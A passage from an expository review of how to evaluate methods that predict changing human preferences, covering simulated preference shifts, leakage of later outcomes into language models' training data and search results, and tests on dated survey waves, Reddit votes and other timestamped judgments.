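Simulation is well suited to finding out why a method fails. On real data, a wrong prediction may come from an outdated model, a careless rater or an unusual prompt, and researchers cannot rerun history to isolate the cause. Son and colleagues controlled the labels, so they could move the preference change from step 51 to step 81 and attribute the loss of accuracy to the shortage of new data. Li and colleagues could add a single sentence to a conversation and see whether the answer changed.

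A model also cannot have memorised what a fictional restaurant owner will want in December. This protection weakens over time, because the HorizonBench questions are public and later models may train on them. It is also incomplete in the opinion data, because the drift from US to German opinion is simulated but the final German answers come from real surveys.

The designer of a simulation decides how preferences change, and that decision can favour one method over another. In the experiments with NS-DPO, preferences change once, settle for at least 20 steps and never return to their earlier state. This suits any method that gives less weight to older data. Suppose that all preferences reversed at step 81 but went back to the original ones at step 101. DPO, which had continued to fit the old majority, would then match current preferences better than NS-DPO. Seasonal tastes or a short-lived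 fashion could produce such a pattern. A simulation with a single schedule can show that a method handles that schedule, but repeating it with new random seeds adds no evidence about other schedules.

In HorizonBench, the designer's influence is less visible because a language model chooses how each event affects the user. A tested model could score well by sharing the generator's assumptions about how people react, for example that a new chief executive will want blunter advice. Agreement with human readers was 86.7%, so people mostly share these assumptions. But the readers were predicting what the user would want, and people may be wrong about how events change others, or even themselves.

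A more convincing simulation would base the timing, size and direction of its preference changes on data from real people, and would fix several schedules of change before testing any method. These schedules should include periods without change, changes just before the test and returns to an earlier preference. The ratings from the 13-week study could supply some of these schedules, but they cover only six two-week intervals, which is too short to show whether a change in preference after an event lasts a year.

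## Models that have already read the outcome

A test on real preference data can leak information about later preferences even when every comparison is in the right order. Suppose an evaluator trains a reward model only on comparisons from before the origin and tests it on later ones. Reward models usually start out as language models, and this one's base model may have been trained on text written years after the origin. If that text describes how preferences changed, the reward model can seem to predict a change that was already described in its base model's training data. The text can reveal the answers indirectly even if it contains none of the test comparisons, because later events shape both how people answer and what they write.

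Nearly all the evidence on this pretraining leakage comes from finance and forecasting, where researchers ask language models to predict past events as if they had not happened yet.

### COVID-19 in forecasts from 2019

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The calls took place from September to November 2019. The prompt included the date of the call, told the model to consider only information up to then, and asked for the company's risks in 2020. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the term did not exist at the time of the calls. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2%.

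Most leaks are harder to spot. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of these answers, but in only 2.2% of answers when the model predicted 2019 risks from 2018 calls. When Sarkar and Vafa added "supply chain" to the list, the figures were 26.6% and 19.7%. A reader couldn't tell from a single answer whether a warning about supply chains came from good judgment or from memory.

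To test whether a model was recalling outcomes rather than predicting them, Sarkar and Vafa looked for events that nobody could have predicted. They gave the model short biographies of the two leading candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Even in races with a margin of 0.5% to 2%, which are close to coin tosses, the model named the winner 70% to 80% of the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. If its editors had updated them after the elections, some of the accuracy came from the prompt and not from the model's memory. This kind of test can reveal a leak, but a model that fails it may still have read the outcomes.

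Removing names and dates from a text does not reliably stop a model from inferring them. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified the company in 70% of the calls, and in 61% when they removed its products too. With the dates removed, its guesses of the year correlated with the true year at 0.79.

### Questions and search results that give away the answer

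A model may be able to infer an outcome it has never read about if the evaluator chose the questions with hindsight. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an evaluator in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already "no". A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing that she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another were open to this kind of reasoning. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

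Questions that researchers generate from old news have a similar flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions. Without seeing any news, it got up to 80% right on a four-choice version, where guessing would get 25%.

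Preference tests could have the same problem. If an evaluator picks topics because opinion on them later shifted, a method that predicts change on every topic will seem more accurate than it is. As with survivorship, the evaluator should choose topics using only what was known at the forecast origin.

Search tools can also reveal the outcome to a model, even when the search is limited to pages dated before it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 featured the city's Institute of Virology. One page dated January 2024 mentioned that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's search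 engines rank old pages partly by what later became important.

A model may have seen data from after its official training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It denied knowing about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in November, but gave the correct date when the prompt gave its cutoff as November. They concede that it could have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A stated cutoff may also leave out preference data that the developer collected after the main training text. Llama 2's main text ended in September 2022, but its tuning data ran to July 2023. In a test of changing preferences, data from those extra months could contain the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not change the model or its built-in instructions later.

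### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot measure leakage

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. A model that does much better on the earlier events appears to have memorised them. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is not enough on its own, because a score combines skill, recency and leakage. Skill is the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Recency is legitimate knowledge of the period around the cutoff, which becomes less useful for events further past it. Leakage is knowledge of the outcomes. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff date, so either can raise a model's score on earlier events.

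To demonstrate this, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from prediction markets and forecasting sites. All the outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. They measured error with the Brier score, (P − Y)², where P is the predicted probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For each model, they calculated how far it beat the human forecasters' combined prediction, and compared the earlier half of the questions with the later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would have flagged them for leakage even though leakage was impossible.

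The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on that period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. This fits their explanation that a longer test period includes more stale knowledge. However, the confidence intervals still included gaps of 0.04. The check would also miss a stated cutoff that was a couple of months too early, because March 2026 is at least three months after the stated cutoffs of the four flagged models.

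The general argument needs only one equation. Let m be the average error that the evaluator observes, m₀ the error the model would make with legitimate knowledge alone, and L the reduction due to leakage:

m = m₀ − L.

After the cutoff, L is zero, so the evaluator observes m₀ directly. Before the cutoff, she observes only m₀ − L. Suppose the error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The model may have had more legitimate information about the earlier period, with m₀ = 0.15 and no leakage. Or m₀ may have been 0.20 with leakage of 0.05, or 0.25 with leakage of 0.10. Since a Brier score cannot exceed 1, any leakage from 0 to 0.85 fits the data. More questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not narrow that range.

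Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either. If a model's error is 0.20 in both periods, but would have been 0.25 on the earlier questions had it not seen the outcomes, then leakage lowered its error on those questions by 0.05.

### How much a partial leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a model gains if it only half remembers an outcome. They assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast H to the true outcome:

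P = (1 − w)H + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so the squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest error b₀ = (H − Y)². The gain from leakage is the difference:

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, so half the leaked signal brings three quarters of the full gain. For example, suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.36. Leakage at w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.09, a gain of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36. If the honest forecast had been 90%, leakage could have cut the error by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most on questions where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong, and these are the questions that distinguish methods after a break in preferences.

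To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Training on the outcomes lowered the error by about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the reduction rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula's prediction fell within the confidence interval in seven of ten groups. Its largest miss was an overestimate for the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read.

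The 75% figure depends on squaring the error, so it does not apply to reward accuracy. For success rates, Zhang and Stadie derive a gain of w(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the honest success rate and w is the chance that the model recalls the answer, so halving the recall halves the gain. In the two-year example, suppose raters now prefer the concise answer, and a reward model trained on old comparisons uses leaked knowledge of the switch in half of the new ones. It is right 70% of the time in that half and 30% in the rest, or 50% overall, a gain of 20 points out of a possible 40. But if the leak shifts rewards toward the concise answer by a similar amount in every comparison, accuracy may stay at 30% until the concise answer scores higher than the detailed one, and then jump to 70%.

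### Measuring leakage with a known cutoff or a clean control

Scores alone cannot show how much outcome data leaked into training, so the evaluator needs outside information, such as the model's training cutoff date. Predictions based on legitimate knowledge should get worse gradually over time, but memorised outcomes only help up to the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff therefore measures the leakage just before it.

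This requires an accurate date, and it reveals little about leakage further back. The jump can also be too small, because some outcomes are nearly settled before the cutoff and text about the latest events may not have reached the training data in time. It can be too large as well. In the experiment with the two copies, the jump was 0.052, although the documents had lowered the error by only 0.024 per question on average. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were "no", which taught the model to lean towards "no". This barely raised its error before the cutoff, but raised it by 0.028 afterwards, when more answers were "yes".

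An evaluator can also estimate leakage using a control model that has not seen any of the outcomes. The evaluator compares how much each model's error rises from the earlier period to the later one, and attributes the tested model's excess rise to leakage. If the tested model's error goes from 0.15 to 0.20 and the control's from 0.22 to 0.25, leakage accounts for 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, and the tested model's corrected error for the earlier period is 0.17. The control can be weaker overall, but its legitimate knowledge must fade at the same rate as the tested model's.

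A much older control breaks this rule because it has little recent knowledge to lose, so the tested model's more recent knowledge looks like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a Qwen3.5 model, the leakage estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither estimate was significant. A control whose knowledge fades faster than the tested model's hides leakage instead. With GPT-5 as the control, none of five models showed significant leakage, but the test could reliably detect only effects above 0.046 to 0.098, about two to four times the average gain from the planted documents.

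The clearest result for a recent model combined both approaches. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leaked answers. GPT-5.5's advantage over such forecasts from two related models dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff of December 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same method produced changes of up to 0.048 at dates that were not cutoffs. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant change of 0.034, possibly because those models had memorised some of the same outcomes.

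A change in preferences near the training cutoff can look like leakage. Suppose raters switch preferences after month 16, just as the base model's training text ends. A reward model trained on comparisons through month 12 is right 70% of the time before the cutoff and 30% after it. An evaluator who looked only for a drop in accuracy at the cutoff would report 40 points of leakage when there was none. A control reward model, trained on the same comparisons but with an older base model, would also lose 40 points. The difference between the two drops would be zero, which is the correct estimate of leakage. When preferences change, using a clean control is therefore safer than relying on a known cutoff alone.

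### Models trained only on text up to a date

Researchers can avoid leakage, rather than measure it, by training a language model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The instruction-tuning examples also came from each year's documents, so that tuning would not introduce later information. In a test on stock returns, models that had read text from the outcome period gained a premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation over what a model without that text could achieve.

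The main drawback is that every cutoff requires a full training run, which keeps the models small. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. It approaches Gemma-3-4B and the older LLaMA-7B in language comprehension, but leading open models are much stronger. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the accuracy of their own dated models as a conservative lower bound. A larger model might predict more, even without having seen the outcome.

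Clean text is also hard to guarantee. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google". Sarkar and Vafa add that old text can leak later outcomes if someone selected it with hindsight, for example by keeping only news about companies that survived.

Zhang and Stadie object that a clean model would be too outdated to stand in for the frontier model under test. This matters less when comparing two alignment methods, which only requires starting both from the same clean model. But the ranking might not hold for larger models. LifeAlign's lead over replaying old examples, for instance, varied widely even between base models of similar size. Yearly cutoffs also limit the choice of origins. A test starting at the end of June would have to use the previous December's model, which lacks six months of knowledge it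 could legitimately have.

### Filtering the reasons for a forecast

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, a method that works with existing models. The model searches for pages from before the origin and writes a forecast with its reasons. A second step splits the reasons into single claims and checks when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new version. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

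To measure leakage, the researchers estimated how much each claim contributed to the forecast and added up the share from claims dated after the origin. The table shows results for a Qwen3.5 model. Early questions had outcomes before the model's cutoff, and late questions had outcomes after it. Accuracy is 100% minus the Brier score. In the stock task, the model ranked companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, and a random ranking would score 0.5.

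| Method | Leakage, early questions | Accuracy, early questions | Leakage, late questions | Leakage, stocks | Score, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later information | 5.2% | 80.5% | 0.6% | 26% | 0.704 |
| Instruction and claim check | 1.6% | 79.9% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.602 |
| Instruction and dated search | 13.1% | 85.4% | 16.7% | 73% | 0.724 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 83.9% | 3.7% | 12% | 0.613 |

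The model could not have memorised the outcomes of the late questions, so the 16.7% must come almost entirely from search results that the date filter missed. TimeSPEC removed most of this leakage and kept most of the accuracy that search had added. On the stock task, it scored 0.091 lower than the instruction alone, a drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute to removing knowledge of the pandemic. They say the remaining score is what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time, but 12% of the reasoning behind it still came from later information. Filtering did not lower the score on predictions of US Supreme Court rulings, where older evidence is more useful.

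As the researchers acknowledge, TimeSPEC blocks later knowledge without removing it from the model. Their measure also covers only the reasons a model writes down, so a model that relied on its memory of the outcome but gave plausible reasons from before it would appear free of leakage. Each forecast needs extra searches and model calls, and measuring its leakage takes more. A more basic limit for preference tests is that an ordinary reward model produces a number without reasons, so there is nothing to filter. The method could work only for AI judges that explain their choices.

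### Waiting for new data

Paleka and colleagues prefer to test forecasts on events that have not happened yet, as do Zhang and Stadie. To test predictions of preferences this way, an evaluator would fix the models, settings and scoring rule, store the predictions, and then collect new comparisons. No base model could have been trained on the new answers, because they did not exist when the models were fixed. The evaluator also could not choose settings after seeing the results.

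Testing against future preferences is slow. A test with a six-month horizon takes six months, and a newer model may have replaced the tested one by then. Some companies collect comparisons every week, so short-horizon results could arrive quickly. But breaks in preferences occur at irregular intervals. If none occurs during the test, the evaluator learns only how the methods compare when there is no break, and observing six breaks could take many years.

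An evaluator can shorten the wait by testing an older model on comparisons collected since its release. But she may already know how preferences changed in that period, so oracle tuning remains possible. For new models, the period between cutoff and test is shrinking. Paleka and colleagues point out that training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates while new models appear more often. This leaves fewer questions to test on, most of them with short horizons.

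### What could leak about preferences

These studies measured leakage in forecasts of elections, share prices and other events. Reward models plausibly leak in the same way, but this is an inference, and the risk probably depends on how public the preferences are.

The risk is greatest with published results. A language model's training data may include the results of a survey wave that a researcher later asks it to forecast, or news reports about them. It may also include vote counts and public rankings of chatbots. Sarkar and Vafa's work on close elections suggests that models can retain even results that few people outside a district would remember. ProgressGym's proxies for past centuries carry a similar risk because they started from a modern model.

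Private comparisons are much safer. If a company never publishes its raters' choices, a base model from another developer cannot have memorised them. But its training text may still describe the change in taste behind them. Suppose in the two-year example that users complain online about long-winded chatbots from month 17, and a base model's training text runs to month 20. A reward model built on that model may score the concise answer higher even if the evaluator trains it only on comparisons through month 15, when raters still preferred detail.

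Such a test can be unfair even when every method starts from the same base model. One method may stay close to the base model and keep much of what it learned about later preferences, while another fits the old comparisons closely and overwrites that information. If the first method uses the leaked preference in half of the comparisons after the switch, it scores 50%, while the second scores 30%. The first would seem better at anticipating change, but only because it kept more of the leaked information.

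An evaluator can check for this by scoring the base model on the later comparisons before training it on any old ones. If the model already favours the new preference, the test is suspect, although the model might favour concise answers for unrelated reasons. Repeating the test with a base model whose training text ends before month 16 would help show which explanation is right.

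## Tests on dated surveys and votes, 2025 and 2026

While evaluators wait for new comparisons, they can test methods on opinions recorded years ago. Large surveys repeat the same questions every few years, and websites store each post's date and votes. Two studies from 2026 used survey records to test whether language models can predict or recall changes in people's values. Two others, from 2025 and 2026, trained models on older votes and similar judgments and tested them on later ones.

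### Survey waves as test dates

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust, in rounds called waves. The fifth, sixth and seventh waves took place in the United States in 2006, 2011 and 2017, and in China a year later each time. An evaluator can use one wave as the origin and the next as the test, which gives a horizon of about six years.

The seventh wave took place in 2017 in the United States but in 2023 in India, so a test across countries needs each country's own fieldwork year rather than the wave number. A forecaster also could not have used the results until they came out, some time after the fieldwork.

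Each wave interviews different people, unlike the 13-week study behind HorizonBench, so comparing waves shows how a population's answers changed but not who changed their mind. The questions can also change. One asks people to choose up to five cards naming qualities that children should learn at home. Later waves added cards, including "good manners" in the seventh. A new card can take choices away from the old ones even if nobody's values have changed.

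The main limit is the number of waves. Only 40 countries took part in the seventh wave and at least two of the three before it, which gives 94 changes from one wave to the next. Most of these countries moved in the same broad direction, so the changes are far from independent.

### Predicting the seventh wave

Pi, Miao and colleagues (*Beyond Static Snapshots*, 2026) tested whether language models could predict answers in the seventh wave. They sorted respondents into 28 Chinese and 23 US groups by sex, age, education and income, and used the most common answer in each group as that group's answer. They then fine-tuned five open models to predict a group's answer in the sixth wave from its answer in the fifth. In the test, they gave the models a group's answer from the sixth wave and asked for its answer in the seventh.

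The experiment compared three set-ups. The simplest described the group and asked the question, without fine-tuning or a previous answer. The second used the fine-tuned model and the previous answer. The third also told the model about three news events. Software chose these events by looking up which of ten value categories, such as security or religion, the question belonged to, and finding the events whose descriptions were closest in meaning to that category. A language model then wrote a short account of how the events might have affected the group's answer.

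The score is the share of exact matches, with partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales. The table covers questions that appeared in all three waves, 98 for China and 111 for the United States.

| Model | China: group only | China: previous answer | China: answer and events | US: group only | US: previous answer | US: answer and events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 | 52.3 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
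| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 66.1 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 73.6 |
| GLM4-9B | 53.0 | 63.8 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.5 | 53.1 | 77.4 | 52.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Mistral3-7B | 43.9 | 60.2 | 72.0 | 52.7 | 68.7 | 72.4 |

GLM4-9B did best of the five on questions that were missing from the fifth wave, and so from the fine-tuning data, with 86.8 for China and 77.3 for the United States.

These apparently high scores are hard to judge because the results do not include a persistence baseline, which would simply copy the group's previous answer from the prompt. A group's most common answer changes only when another option overtakes it, which may be rare over six years. If 80% of the answers stayed the same, copying would get 80% exactly right, about as good as the best models. The five models given the previous answer scored between 53.1 and 71.2 on the Chinese questions, so they cannot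 all have been copying it, or their scores would have been the same. The table does not show whether departing from the previous answer raised or lowered their scores.

Pi and colleagues could answer this with their existing data by scoring the copying rule and reporting accuracy separately for answers that changed and answers that did not. Copying gets all the unchanged answers right and no others, so a model improves on copying only if it gets more changed answers right than unchanged answers wrong.

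Some of the changes may also be sampling noise. The US group whose values shifted most, high-income women aged 18 to 44 with a middle level of education, had 7 respondents in the sixth wave and 18 in the seventh. If 60% of such women favour one of two answers, a random sample of seven will show a majority for the other answer 29% of the time. The Chinese group with the largest shift had 217 and 129 respondents, so its shift is much less likely to be noise.

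### Events from after the origin

The set-up with events resembles estimating current opinion from an old survey and recent news. It is not a forecast from the sixth wave, because the event lists run up to the year before the seventh wave. They include the Chinese Communist Party's 19th National Congress, held in October 2017, which nobody could have put in a prompt in 2012. Such estimates can be useful, for instance when a new survey would cost too much, but the extra accuracy does not show that the method can predict opinion further ahead.

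Pi and colleagues also seem to have chosen the number of events on the test wave. They tried one to five events, found that three worked best, and describe no separate validation data. Their follow-up comparison with three events gives scores of 72.19 for China and 60.94 for the United States, identical to scores they report elsewhere for the seventh wave. Choosing the number this way would be oracle tuning, though mild, since there were only five options. They could have avoided it by holding back some questions when fine-tuning on the fifth and sixth waves, and choosing the number of events on those.

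In the follow-up, the models were also sensitive to what the prompt contained. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 on the Chinese questions with the previous answer alone, 72.2 with three well-matched events added, and 49.6 with three random events added. The last score is below the 59.8 it got from the group description with no history. Irrelevant news apparently stopped it from using the previous answer well.

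All the models came out years after the seventh wave, so their training text may have described its results. When the prompt named only the group, they scored between 44 and 60, so they could not simply reproduce the answers. But the model that described the effects of each event may have been trained on text showing how opinion moved afterwards, and its descriptions could have reflected this without quoting any survey.

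### Whether models remember how countries changed

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, directly studied how much language models retain about past surveys. They asked four models to estimate how people in each of the 40 countries would answer ten survey questions. Some prompts named only the country, and others also named the year of a particular survey wave. The answers place a country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map.

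When given only a country's name, the models placed it, on average, 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest survey position. They were much worse at describing how countries' positions had changed.

| Model | Average lag in years | Share of real change | Step alignment, correct order | Step alignment, shuffled | Reversals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 56% | 0.404 | 0.281 | 1 of 6 |
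| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 68% | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 58% | 0.288 | 0.240 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 45% | 0.350 | 0.265 | 1 of 6 |

Daryani and colleagues measured the lag for the 36 countries that had clearly moved. They found the wave closest to each model's placement when the prompt gave no year, then counted the years from that wave to the country's latest one. The lags varied a good deal around their averages. For Gemini and Qwen the median lag was zero, because more than half of their placements were closest to the latest wave.

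The measure is also biased toward a positive lag, even when errors are random, because a placement can be closest to an older wave but never to a future one. Claude's placements were on average 0.180 units from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before, a difference so small that chance could have decided which wave was closer for many countries. The models may well be out of date, but probably by less than 4.5 to 7.0 years.

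The evidence that models understate change is stronger. In ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the median model estimate covered 45% to 68% of the real change, and the shortfall was significant for all four models. Across all 36 countries, it was significant only for Claude and GPT. In the four most stable countries, the models showed more change than the survey did.

### Separating timing from the general trend

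Most of the countries became more secular and more focused on self-expression over the period. A model could therefore get the direction right in most cases by moving every country the same way, without knowing anything about when a particular country changed. Daryani and colleagues designed a test to separate the two:

1. For each pair of successive waves, take the step that the country made on the map and the step that the model gave it.
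2. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two steps. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Average over the country's steps.
3. Shuffle the model's steps across the periods, compute the average again, and take the mean over the shuffles.
4. Subtract the shuffled figure from the original one. The difference is the timing signal.

Suppose a country first becomes more secular and then, in the next period, more focused on self-expression. One model makes the same two moves in the same order, so its alignment is 1. Swapping its two steps puts each at right angles to the real one, so the alignment drops to 0. The mean over both orders is 0.5, and subtracting it from the original alignment of 1 gives a timing signal of 0.5. A second model moves the country diagonally in both periods. It can finish in the right place, but its alignment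 is 0.71 in either order, so its timing signal is zero.

The timing signal was 0.123 for Gemini (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.203) and 0.085 for Claude, whose interval barely excluded zero. The signals for GPT and Qwen were not significant. Even for Gemini, about 70% of the alignment remained after shuffling, so most of the apparent knowledge of a country's path was the trend that countries shared.

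Most countries had only three waves, which give two steps. This test is weakest with two steps because a random order is correct half the time. In the 14 countries with four waves, the signal rose to 0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT, all significant. Qwen's signal was still close to zero, although Qwen covered more of the real distance than any other model, so a score based only on the start and end of each path would have ranked it too high.

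Forecasters could use the same check. A method that predicts a steady trend in preferences will often get the direction right over several years, so only the order of the steps shows whether it predicted particular changes.

### Reversals and what a model may have read

In six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), values moved one way and then largely turned back. With four models, this gives 24 cases. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the same wave and moved at least half as far as the real values did around the turn. Seven cases had a sharp enough turn, and four of those also moved far enough: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned by 150 degrees at the right wave but covered only 19% of the real distance.

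Even the count of four successes may be too high, because some sharp turns could happen by chance. If a model's two steps pointed in random directions, the turn between them would be at least 120 degrees a third of the time, or in 8 of 24 cases. Real models tend to move steadily, so their rate of accidental turns is probably lower. Counting their sharp turns in countries that never reversed would measure that rate.

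The earlier survey waves had been public for years when developers trained these models. Daryani and colleagues did not check the models' training data, and they note that a simple question about a year may not draw out everything a model has learned. Still, their findings suggest that exposure to survey results does not guarantee accurate recall of how opinion changed.

This does not make old surveys safe as test data. A model that estimates recent values well and past values poorly can still appear to have foresight. Suppose a country's score on one axis was 0.20 in 2005, 0.30 in 2012 and 0.50 in 2018. A model that has learned the recent figure but understates change by half might estimate 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48. In a test from 2012, persistence would miss the 2018 score by 0.20 and the model by only 0.02. The model's larger errors for 2005 and 2012, at 0.13 and 0.09, reveal the leak, because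 someone forecasting in 2012 would have known the scores for those years better than the score for 2018. Asking a model about the waves before the forecast origin is therefore an easy check for leaked knowledge of the outcome, and Pi and colleagues' test could have included it.

### Accuracy on later votes

Votes on websites provide far more data than surveys, at much shorter intervals. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2022 posts from 45 Reddit communities to predict which of two comments got more net votes. Their own model, PrefPalette, which takes into account traits such as humour and politeness, was right 84.9% of the time on held-out posts from 2022 but only 69.3% on posts from January 2023. ValueScope, an earlier model that uses information about when comments appeared, fell from 83.7% to 68.0%. A plain reward model without that information fell from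 80.9% to 56.2%.

PrefPalette stayed first, so the test within 2022 would have led to the same choice. But in that test the plain reward model was only 4 points worse than PrefPalette, while a month later the difference was 13.

The tastes of 45 communities are unlikely to have changed enough in one month to explain a drop of 15 points or more. The January data may have been harder to predict. Li and colleagues used data collected that same month, so the newest comments may have had little time to gather votes. With one test month and no model retrained on later data, a change in preferences is only one possible explanation for the drop.

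Retraining would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model trained on old votes scores 70% on old posts and 60% on new ones. A second model, whose training data include new votes, scores 62% on the same new posts. At most 2 of the 10 lost points come from the first model being out of date. The other 8 come from harder posts or noisier votes, which affect both models.

### Training up to a cutoff year

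Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in an appendix to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts with 317 million naturally occurring human judgments, such as upvotes on jokes, acceptances of academic papers and editors' choices of news stories. They mainly wanted to find out how much of people's taste can be put into words, so they compared a full model, which learns from the texts themselves, with a criteria model, which uses only scores on explicit criteria such as whether a joke misdirects the reader.

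In the main experiments, training and test data come from the same years and differ in context, for example in the question that an answer responds to. For the test over time, Spangher and colleagues picked a cutoff year for each task, the latest that left at least 15% of the dated items after it. They retrained the full model on items up to that year and compared it with the original on held-out items from later years:

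drift = AUC of the model trained on all years − AUC of the model trained up to the cutoff.

AUC measures how well a model ranks preferred items above the others. Positive drift means the model trained on early data did worse.

| Task | Trained through | Later test items | AUC, all years | AUC, early years | Drift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that news outlets covered | 2021 | 203 | 0.734 | 0.668 | 0.066 (0.005 to 0.106) |
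| Upvotes on Reddit jokes | 2018 | 781 | 0.783 | 0.741 | 0.042 (0.020 to 0.057) |
| Papers accepted at ICLR, an AI conference | 2024 | 413 | 0.796 | 0.785 | 0.011 (−0.007 to 0.030) |
| Papers chosen for special presentation | 2024 | 397 | 0.595 | 0.587 | 0.009 (−0.041 to 0.060) |
| Most-read BBC articles | 2022 | 1,535 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.007 (−0.001 to 0.015) |

Drift was clear for press releases and jokes but too small to distinguish from zero for the other three tasks. The ICLR result is reassuring only for the short term, because the test covers one year after the cutoff. The model for special presentations was initially not much better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

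### What a random split would have concealed

A random split across all years would have had the same flaw as the main experiments, because the training data would have included other items from the test years. For press releases, a random split would have given an AUC of about 0.73, while a model built at the end of 2021 would have reached 0.67 on the next two years.

It would also have changed the comparison between methods. The table below shows how far the full model led the criteria model on the same later items, first with both trained on all years and then with both trained only on the early ones.

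| Task | Full model's lead, all years | Full model's lead, early years |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Jokes | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| ICLR acceptance | 0.156 | 0.144 |
| Special presentation | 0.107 | 0.081 |
| BBC articles | 0.049 | 0.046 |

The ranking reversed on press releases, and the full model's lead almost disappeared on jokes. It stayed ahead on the three tasks with little drift, so a random split would have given the same winner there.

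The reversal for press releases is tentative, since the test had only 203 items and the study gives no interval for the reversed lead. The comparison also favours the criteria model, because Spangher and colleagues retrained the part that combines the scores but had found the criteria themselves using data from all years. A criterion that matters only to later readers could therefore help the "early" criteria model. On six of ten tasks, this model drifted by no more than 0.01 in either direction, which shows that the weights of the criteria held up well. It does not show whether someone in 2018 or 2021 would have thought of the same criteria.

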